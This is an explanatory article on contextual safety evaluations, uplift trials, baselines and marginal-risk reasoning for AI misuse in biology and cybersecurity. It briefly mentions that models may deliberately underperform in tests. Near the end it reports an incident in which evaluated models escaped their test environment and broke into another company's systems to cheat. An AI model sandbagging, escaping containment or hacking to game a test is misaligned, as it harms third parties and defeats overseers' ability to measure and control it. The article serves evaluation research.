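# Contextual safety evaluations: measuring how access to an AI model changes harmful outcomes

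## Two questions about a dangerous model: what it can output and what people can do with it

A contextual safety evaluation tests how access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model changes what people do or what happens in the world. AI developers and independent evaluators run these tests mostly because they are concerned about severe misuse. They want to know whether someone trying to make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or defraud strangers would get further with the model than without it. A model safety evaluation is narrower because it examines only the model's outputs, with no user and no comparison with what would happen without the model. Developers publish far more results about outputs than about people, and it is often unclear how much the output results imply about what people can do with a model.

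The gap appears within a single document, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Reflection AI, the company that trained it, gave it 107 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed that test to measure practical knowledge of virology laboratory work, such as how to find out why an experiment failed. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

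Beam's test result does not show how much it would help someone planning an attack with a virus. Reflection AI cautions that the test does not directly assess whether the model is willing to give harmful help, whether laboratory work would succeed, or how much the model improves a user's performance. The company also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users scored zero, which limits how much Beam can have helped them. But because nobody worked without a model, the trial cannot show how much better anyone who scored above zero did than they would have with a search engine.

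Larger developers are in much the same position. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full virology test, which includes images. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Its successor outscored every expert on all four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Anthropic published similar figures in September 2026 in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safety measures) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. Despite this result, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the company's own danger threshold, defined as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophe. It applied the protections required for models above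 that threshold as a precaution.

### Capable and useful

The distinction between the two kinds of evaluation comes from an explainer for policymakers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET sums up model safety evaluation as the question "is the model capable?" Evaluators check whether the model can perform a given task, how accurate and reliable its answers are, what it cannot produce, what flaws or biases it has, and how it compares with other or earlier models.

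In a contextual safety evaluation, the evaluator asks "is the model useful?", meaning what a user can do with access to it. The evaluator checks whether the model makes information easier to reach or supplies information that was not available before, and whether an adversary can break through its restrictions. The evaluator also checks whether access raises a malicious person's chance of success or widens the range of plans that person would consider. CSET adds that the answers may depend on the user's expertise. Unlike a capability score, which describes only the model, usefulness also depends on the user, so the same model may do nothing for a novice and a good deal for a specialist.

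CSET divides the design of either kind of evaluation into three steps: deciding what to measure, deciding how to measure it, and interpreting the results. In the first step, an evaluator turns a broad concern into a specific outcome, and then into something measurable. Take the concern that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. One relevant outcome is that the model can write technically sound protocols, and testing its scientific accuracy provides evidence about that. Another is that the model helps a bad actor design a plan, and an evaluator could measure how much planning time it saves. These two measurements can easily produce an alarming result and a reassuring one for the same model. Interpretation is hard because both results are proxy outcomes, which are safe and measurable but stand in for a harm nobody can test directly. CSET asks, for instance, whether someone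 who can gather information and write a plan can also carry it out.

When choosing a method, evaluators have a few standard tools. A benchmark, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, is a fixed, graded set of questions or tasks. Every model gets the same items and is graded with the same answer key, so evaluators can compare scores between models and over time.

An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who have only the tools they would otherwise use, such as internet search. Uplift is the difference the model makes to their performance. The strongest form is a randomized controlled trial, a method from medical research, in which researchers randomly assign participants either to a group that gets the model or to a control group that works without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than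 people who don't, and in a simple comparison that advantage would look like an effect of the model. With enough participants, random assignment tends to even out such differences, so researchers can attribute the remaining gap to the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of this type, all but one of which were randomized trials with a control group.

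These methods reveal little without a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools and related resources contrasts two cases. In one, an attacker tricks a company's AI assistant into emailing out confidential information. In the other, an assistant working for a well-meaning user destroys digital infrastructure on its own. The actor, the harm and the downstream effects all differ, so a tool that tests for the first case does not fully represent the risk of the second. Anthropic also separates its biological threat models. One concerns existing weapons and people with undergraduate-level science training, and the virology test is relevant to it. Another concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.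 Anthropic used biological design tasks for this threat model, including one that 57 skilled people had also attempted.

Some tests fall between knowledge quizzes and trials with human participants. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of when models refuse biological requests, describes a progression from knowledge benchmarks, to applied benchmarks in which a model carries out research-relevant tasks, to studies of human performance. In SecureBio's applied tests, the model works as an agent, planning, writing code and running scientific software over many steps. These are still model safety evaluations, however realistic the task, because no person takes part. But they come closer to measuring how useful a model would be to someone, since a model that can finish a task unaided requires less skill from its user. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends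 that every uplift study include a condition in which the model works alone. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether a person collaborated with the model or just passed on its output.

### Does red-teaming count as contextual?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output or looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from assisting harm. The term became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security specialists adopted it, and the AI field borrowed it from cybersecurity, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*

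CSET counts red-teaming as a contextual safety evaluation, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Red-teaming involves people playing a role, since every tester acts as the adversary in the adversarial testing that CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes. CSET's list of contextual questions also includes whether an adversary can break through a model's protections. And red-teaming has the usual weakness of research on people, because its results vary with the testers' expertise, teamwork and even mood, which evaluators can't fully standardise.

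Vaccaro and colleagues instead group red-teaming with static benchmarks and human raters, as existing methods that don't measure uplift. They call current practice "elicitation-centric" because an exercise ends as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. Red-teaming reports also rarely include a baseline measurement of what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming involves people interacting with computers, but object that it often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate. Some of the criticism comes from inside CSET. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster by Ji and Shea-Blymyer for the security conference DEF CON 34, lists a lack of scientific grounding and inconsistent testing practices among the field's serious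 problems.

In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, expert red-teamers rated the model's uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No control group worked from textbooks and web search alone, so each expert had to judge the baseline. The biology experts gave a median of 2. Among the chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. Perhaps the third chemist used the model badly, tried a harder scenario, or was less easily impressed, but without a control group we can't tell which.

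Much of the dispute depends on which contextual question an exercise addresses. Testing whether an adversary can defeat a model's safeguards requires no control group, because without the model there are no safeguards to defeat. CSET's classification fits that case well. Testing whether the adversary gains anything by defeating them does require a comparison, and the critics are right that an exercise that stops when the model gives a harmful answer is evidence about outputs, even if a person wrote the prompts. Longer exercises can still reveal things about use that no benchmark would. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while users who didn't carried the errors into their plans. This is a useful finding about people, although it comes without an estimate of how much better or worse they would have done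 without the model.

### Context as knowledge of the user

Researchers also use "context" to mean the user's circumstances, a sense that has little to do with adversaries. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied the advice that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave on health and personal finance. Starting from Reddit posts, they wrote questions that anyone might ask, and they had professionals in the two fields invent client profiles of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several compounding problems, such as low income, chronic illness and isolation. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once given a particular client's profile.

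The rating fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients, although the advice had not changed. It stayed level or rose slightly for clients of low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five personal facts to the questions to test whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. The ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The results did not differ significantly between the facts professionals thought most relevant and the facts users said they were most likely to disclose.

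The exact size of these drops is somewhat uncertain, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the o3 ratings against human experts' ratings and used only three profiles per level of vulnerability for each theme. But the direction was the same for all three models and in both fields.

Even taken at face value, the result answers a different question from the one about Beam. The person at risk is the one asking, not the target of a malicious user. Nobody acts on the advice, so the study records a judgement about likely harm rather than a change in behaviour. It also doesn't compare the advice with what these clients would have done without the model, which might have been asking a relative, reading a forum or doing nothing. The two conditions differ in what the rater knows, not in access to the model. In CSET's terms, this is a model safety evaluation with a better-informed grader. A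 contextual version would give some vulnerable people the model and others their usual sources of advice, then track what they decided.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

AI models' scores on biology benchmarks have risen very fast. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, and the top score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period. Most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk soon became so easy that they could not distinguish between strong models, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The virology test was an exception. Even evidence this strong does not settle whether the models are useful to an attacker.

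One reason is that the same information may be available elsewhere. A correct answer shows that the model can supply a fact but, as CSET points out, not how easily a person could find that fact on the internet. The comparison with experts shows that the questions are hard, and perhaps that casual searching would answer few of them, but an expert's score is a poor estimate of what a determined amateur could find in a week with a search engine.

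Users may also fail to apply what a model gives them. A benchmark gives the model a well-formed question and grades the reply, whereas a novice has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases in which a model raises an untrained person's practical skills to competence, as distinct from gains in knowledge. A laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gives this distinction some support, having found a gap between benchmark performance and real-world utility for novices. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar split across the stages of an attack, in which help with ideas is close to its maximum but help across the whole chain is low and uncertain. Because much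 depends on the user, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises evaluators to report uplift separately for each relevant group of users and not to extrapolate from a single benchmark or population.

Another problem is leakage. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, and Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, note that a model may already have seen test items that were supposed to be new to it, in which case a high score would partly reflect memory. Developers can take steps against this. For the virology questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used 350 items held out from training, blocked a list of websites while the model browsed, ran a classifier to flag cheating and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. Leakage is therefore the least fundamental of these problems. Even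 a test without it would not measure what the model adds beyond a search engine or how well unskilled people could use its answers.

Benchmarks can also underestimate a model's capabilities if it refuses to answer, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately underperform in testing. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure would be. They add that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

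Still, benchmarks are quick, repeatable and far less work than a trial with human participants, so developers have good reason to run them first. A low score is informative if the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance, because a model that cannot answer the relevant questions is unlikely to help people much with them. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier because it considers the trials unlikely to change its risk assessment. But several of the strongest models now outscore every expert who has taken the virology test, so the test can no longer show that they would be of little help. Finding out how much these models add to a malicious person's abilities requires comparing people with and without access to them.

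## Uplift and the choice of baseline

A person's uplift is the difference between their result on a task with the model and the result they would have got on the same task, at the same time, without it. A trial can observe only one of these results for each person. Someone who spends a week planning an experiment with a model and then repeats the task without it will use what they learned the first time. An uplift trial therefore uses the control group's average result to estimate how the people with the model would have done without it.

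The average results of two groups do not fully determine how the model affected individuals. Suppose 20% of the control group completes a task and 60% of the group with the model does. The model may have enabled 40% of people to succeed who would otherwise have failed, and changed nothing for anyone else. Or it may have enabled 60% of people to succeed and caused the 20% who would have succeeded unaided to fail. Both possibilities fit the averages, and a bigger trial of the same design would not distinguish them. An evaluator who wants to know how many people become newly able to do harm can conclude only that the share is between 40% and 60%.

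The meaning of "uplift" also varies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use it for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help that bad actors might get with real harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, a comparison that involves no people. Kelly and colleagues also distinguish uplift, which implies an improvement, from the statistical term "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. Not every trial finds an improvement. In one trial listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams with a model scored 0.94 times as well as teams without it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

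### Ratios and differences

That 0.94 is an example of the measure Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people working with the AI, and H is the performance of people working without it. A ratio HAI/H of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that because the units cancel, evaluators can compare ratios across tasks scored in different ways, such as by accuracy, speed or quality. Evaluators could instead report the gain in points, HAI − H.

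The ratio and the difference can disagree about which of two results is worse. Suppose access to a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5% on one task and from 50% to 70% on another. The first effect is much larger by ratio (5 against 1.4) but much smaller by difference (4 percentage points against 20). If a thousand people attempted each task, access would add 40 successes on the first and 200 on the second, so the difference is the better guide for counting additional harm. The ratio is more useful for judging whether past experience still applies. When something that almost never happened becomes five times as likely, its past rarity is no longer much reassurance, and the rare event may be far more destructive than the common one.

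A fixed cut-off for the ratio can miss large effects when many people already succeed unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers, and they suggest that regulators could require a review whenever a ratio passes a set value. But a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't reach 5 on a task that more than 20% of people already complete without the model, however much the model helps the rest.

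The ratio also depends on what the graders count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which biologists wrote a laboratory protocol and graders checked it for 18 critical failures. Biologists using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 failures, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The older model's users therefore had about 1.5 times as many failures, but the newer model's users passed only 1.2 times as many checks (13.7 against 11.4). The difference is 2.3 either way. Ratios are therefore comparable across tasks only if the scores share a meaningful zero and run in the same direction.

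If nobody succeeds without the model, H is 0 and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone incapable of a harmful act into a real threat, which they think calls for the highest scrutiny. This is sensible, but a trial can raise the flag by chance. If 1% of novices could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would contain no successes about nine times in ten. The flag is also the same whether one assisted person in a hundred succeeds or all of them do. Reporting the raw success rates alongside the ratio would address both problems.

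### Comparing people, models and the two together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least two conditions besides the one in which the model works alone. In the human-alone condition, individuals or teams work with web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have, because taking those away would make the model look more useful than it is. In the human-AI condition, people use the model through the interface they would have in real life.

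Comparing these two conditions gives U. Adding the AI-alone result gives a second measure, the synergy ratio:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The denominator is the people's score alone or the model's score alone, whichever is higher. If S is above 1, the people and the model scored higher together than either did alone. The invented scores below all have the same uplift.

| Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | U | S |
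|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 60% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 75% | 60% | 3 | 0.8 |

In the top row, neither the people nor the model could do much alone, so the gain comes from how they worked together, and the result may depend heavily on who the people were. In the middle row, the model alone accounted for most of the performance. In the bottom row, the people would have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

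A low synergy ratio is not reassuring. The people in the bottom row missed 15 points that an attacker could gain by learning to interfere less with the model, so a measured uplift of 3 understates what the model makes possible. Anthropic's protocol trial supports this concern, since its agent-only runs did about as well as the biologists who used the same model.

Uplift also changes with the conditions of use. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to specify in advance, and where possible vary, how familiar participants are with the model, what software tools surround it, how much computing it may use per answer, whether anyone has trained it further for the task, and how many chances users get to learn from earlier attempts. The same model can therefore have several valid uplift values. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 on one biological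 planning task and 1.82 on a virology task.

### The baselines in use

The choice of baseline can affect the measured uplift more than anything about the new model. Suppose people complete a task 60% of the time with the new model. If people with only internet search complete it 20% of the time, the uplift is threefold. If people with an older model complete it 50% of the time, the uplift is 1.2-fold. The new model and its users are the same in both comparisons, but a reader who saw only one of the figures could be alarmed or unconcerned, depending on which one it was.

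*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists four kinds of baseline: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Another paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduces the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only technology available in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper also reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently state which baseline they use.

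An internet-only control group is the usual stand-in for a pre-AI baseline, and it is easy to understand. Amazon's February 2025 safety framework has a similar test, which is whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might include other companies' models, which would make this a post-AI baseline. Microsoft's framework explicitly includes currently available open-weight models in the comparison.

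In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift in chemical and biological work against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, "when AI models were much less capable". A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses the same year, but only for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. As an example of a world without the new model, the footnote gives one with only the best AI models of 2023.

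The trial in the system card doesn't quite match this definition, because its control group had the internet but no AI model, and people in 2023 already had chatbots. If those early models would have helped at all, the comparison overstates uplift relative to 2023. The difference is probably small for a task this specialised, but nobody measured it. The trial also had a group using Opus 4.6, so readers can compare Mythos Preview with a recent model as well as with no model. More trials should include a second comparison group like this, so that readers can see the uplift over each baseline without having to agree on which one is right.

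A baseline depends on the attacker as well as the available tools, because attackers start with different resources and skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes each actor as being on a ladder that leads to a gate, the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. A state programme or a trained expert already has many of the rungs, such as money, materials, staff and expertise, while a novice has few. A model supplies some of the missing rungs, which may be enough for a laboratory that lacks one skill but not for a novice who lacks nearly everything.

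### The marginal-risk argument

The argument for using current tools as the baseline is based on marginal risk, the amount by which a model raises risk above a baseline. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute (total) risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

The argument's first premise is that a decision about a model should depend only on the risk that decision adds. If an attack is equally likely whether or not a developer releases its model, withholding the model protects nobody. The second premise is that the tools people already have determine how much risk a release can add. Someone who can get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or another company's model gains nothing from a new source of it. It follows that a model that only matches existing tools adds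 little risk, even if the help it gives is dangerous, and that strict safeguards on it would achieve little.

Similar reasoning is much older than AI. European transport regulators apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In AI, the argument has been most closely tied to open-weight models. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it matters a great deal what releasing the model adds to the tools already available. Williams and colleagues document the idea's spread in AI by citing works including a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues on the societal impact of open foundation models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, then recommended a marginal-risk framework in its report on models with widely available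 weights. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, pointed to that recommendation when it commented on draft federal guidance about misuse.

The second draft of that guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), adopts both premises. The institute, part of the standards agency NIST, limited the draft's scope to the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. For each threat, the draft advises developers to assess the new model against a baseline of the tools already available to the attacker, including existing models. It also warns that attackers may have tools that suit them better than an AI model, and that existing barriers, such as controls on physical materials, may do more to determine the real risk.

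NIST's version of marginal risk is broader than the uplift a trial can measure. NIST asks developers to consider whether a model makes harm cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale, and how many malicious people there may be. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack and 1% succeed, so there is one successful attack a year. A new model doubles the success rate to 2% and, because the attack now looks feasible, 300 people a year attempt it. Successful attacks rise from one a year to six. An uplift trial would detect only the doubled success rate, because every participant has agreed to attempt the task.

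The premise about existing tools is also weaker than it sounds. Williams and colleagues argue that a company can relax its safeguards to a competitor's level without adding to misuse only if three conditions hold: malicious users know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker may just use the best-known model, and may do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. The premise fails more clearly for accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, because each additional product without good safeguards exposes more people.

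### When the baseline moves

A baseline of "whatever is already public" rises with every release. Suppose 10% of attempts at some harmful task succeed with the tools of 2023, and each of ten successive models raises the success rate by a fifth over the best model before it. After ten releases the rate is about 62%. Each developer can accurately report a 1.2-fold uplift over existing models, but the tenth model's uplift over the tools of 2023 is more than sixfold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

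The effect comes from asking each developer only about its own share, so it occurs even when everyone measures well, although bad measurement would make it worse. A post titled *marginal risk is bs* calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous systems and compares it to a laboratory with poor security judging its own chance of starting a pandemic by what other laboratories are doing. In the discussion under the post, one participant imagines three developers who are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without any given developer it would still be 96%, so each can claim a marginal contribution of 3.2 percentage points. The three contributions add up to only 9.6 points, although the total risk is 99.2%.

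Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has been through five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Meta's 2025 framework can run into the same problem, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this rule would put two equally dangerous models below the threshold if both were on the market, because removing either one would still leave the other to enable the catastrophe.

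Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that, however large the total risk has become, a developer deciding about one model can change only what that model adds. Withholding it wouldn't return risk to its 2023 level. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. But it accepts part of the objection, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is limited. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report. The August 2026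 report covers both absolute and marginal risk, which the commentator thezvi welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Disclosure reveals the accumulation but doesn't stop it. OpenAI's 2025 framework goes a little further by letting the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if they remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's safeguards could still weaken as the rival's do, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models and safeguards to apply such rules reliably.

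The objection seems right that a moving baseline hides how far AI has shifted the danger, which a fixed baseline tracks better. The reply also seems right that a single decision can change only what a particular release adds, and a current baseline is better for measuring that. A fixed baseline becomes less useful over time. Once every public model clears a threshold set against a 2023 baseline, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and by then researchers will struggle to find control participants whose skills and habits have not been shaped by AI. These problems are reasons to publish both comparisons rather than drop the fixed one.

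### Agents that do the whole task

Uplift studies are designed for cases where a person does the task with a model's help. AI agents increasingly do the task themselves, so testing what a model can do may now be enough to show what people can do with it.

If a model can finish a task from start to end, a user who hands over the whole job will get the model's own score. HAI then equals AI, and U becomes AI / H. The user's skill, which was a major reason capability and usefulness differed, no longer affects the score with the model. If novices can't do the task at all on their own, a capability test is enough to show that the model makes it possible for them. Computer intrusion comes closest to this case, because the whole operation takes place on machines that an agent can operate. CSIS concludes that in some domains models can now carry out most, if not all, of the steps themselves.

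Uplift still depends on the baseline, H, even when an agent can complete an attack unaided. The agent adds a great deal if nothing else available can do the same, but very little if last year's free model does it equally well. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases by testing the agent alone. The comparison may no longer need human participants, though, since the evaluator could run the older model on the same task.

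Moreover, few harmful outcomes depend on a single task. CSIS points out that a model can produce propaganda in bulk without supplying an audience that trusts it. In biology, researchers in 2026 used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 that worked. The design step was largely automatic, but the project still needed expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A benchmark of the design step would have shown that the models were very capable, but little about what someone without such a laboratory could do.

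People can also fail to use an agent that would have succeeded. They have to think of giving it the job, get past its safeguards, pay for it, and avoid overruling it when it is right. Failing at any of these can lower HAI below AI, as in the bottom row of the table above, and only a study with human participants would detect that. So the gap between an agent's capability and its usefulness narrows most where the work is entirely digital and the user contributes little beyond a goal. It stays wide where the outcome depends on materials, manual skill or other people's cooperation.

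Some incidents have no user to uplift. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked for the break-in, so there is no person whose unaided performance could serve as H. The remaining comparison is between what happens to a network with such a model running and without it. A trial that gives the model to some people and withholds it from others doesn't estimate that difference.

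## Outcomes and the proxies that stand in for them

Uplift is a change in a measured outcome, and for severe misuse that outcome is almost never the harm itself. Evaluators can't let participants carry out an attack, and waiting for real attacks wouldn't help much, because the worst are so rare that a model could make them several times more likely for years before anyone could detect the increase. Evaluators therefore measure a proxy, and how much they can learn about risk depends on how closely that proxy is related to the harm.

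### From correct answers to observed harm

Evaluations measure five kinds of outcome, listed here from furthest from actual harm to closest: correct answers, a written protocol, an attack plan, physical completion of a harmless stand-in task, and observed harm.

Correct answers, whether from a model or from people using one, are the easiest proxy to collect. They don't measure anything an attacker has to do besides answering questions, and they sometimes leave out part of the intellectual work too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices working on a long virology problem received the published paper that documented the method they needed. The researchers say this made the task closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature from scratch, and probably reduced the uplift they could measure. Some question sets were also designed for other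 purposes. Epoch AI notes that the designers of one multiple-choice benchmark built it for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

A written protocol is a set of instructions for one procedure. Asking someone to write one tests whether they can put the steps in a workable order with enough detail to follow, which a quiz does not. It doesn't test tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready for the next step.

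An attack plan covers more of the steps that lead to harm, usually in less depth. In the trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. A rubric can also miss qualities of the plan itself. In an earlier study of attack planning that CSET cites, a scenario's creativity affected its success, but the rigid grading method did not capture that creativity.

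Having people physically complete a harmless task tests their practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the steps as one continuous project. The trial therefore could not show whether a novice could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. Tests of computer intrusion can be more realistic, because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. However, CSIS cautions that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises.

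Observed harm is the only one of these outcomes that is not a proxy, but it has no control group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted, defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to estimate the harm people would have caused without AI. Anthropic also picked the most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical, so they cannot show how common such harm is. In biology there may be no harm to observe. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), says the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. The block came so early that nobody knows whether the work would have led to better vaccines or to a more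 dangerous virus.

An outcome closer to the harm doesn't necessarily test everything that a more distant one does. For example, a laboratory trial that supplies the equipment doesn't test whether participants could acquire it, which an attack plan has to address. An evaluator who can run only one laboratory trial may therefore still learn something from a planning exercise.

### What evaluators count

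After choosing an outcome, an evaluator has to decide how to score it. Kelly and colleagues say a score has construct validity if it measures the ability in question, rather than something narrower that is easy to grade. They warn that a test may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, and that scores may rise because AI makes answers longer or more fluent.

The success rate is the share of participants who meet a standard set in advance. It is easy to interpret but wastes information when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial, only nine of 153 participants completed the core sequence, too few to reveal much about the model's effect. Milestones are intermediate standards that record partial progress. For the cell culture task, success meant keeping cells healthy through three consecutive rounds of growth and transfer, and the milestone was one round at a lower standard.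 The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But partial progress is weaker evidence of danger than success, because someone who completes most of a procedure may still produce nothing.

Time taken is hard to analyse because people who never finish have no finishing time. If a model helps slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, comparing only the finishers can make the model seem to slow people down. One solution, which the laboratory trial used, is to average the time spent up to a fixed cut-off, so that people still working at the cut-off count as having taken the whole period.

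A critical failure is an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Evaluators count critical failures because an average score can hide them. A protocol with 19 of its 20 steps right scores 95% but won't work if the wrong step is essential. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a sample grading scheme that gives no credit for a step with such an error. But the count can also mislead, because a protocol with one critical failure fails just as surely as a protocol with six. Cutting the average from six to three may therefore leave nobody with a working procedure. The reduction matters most if users can find and fix the remaining errors.

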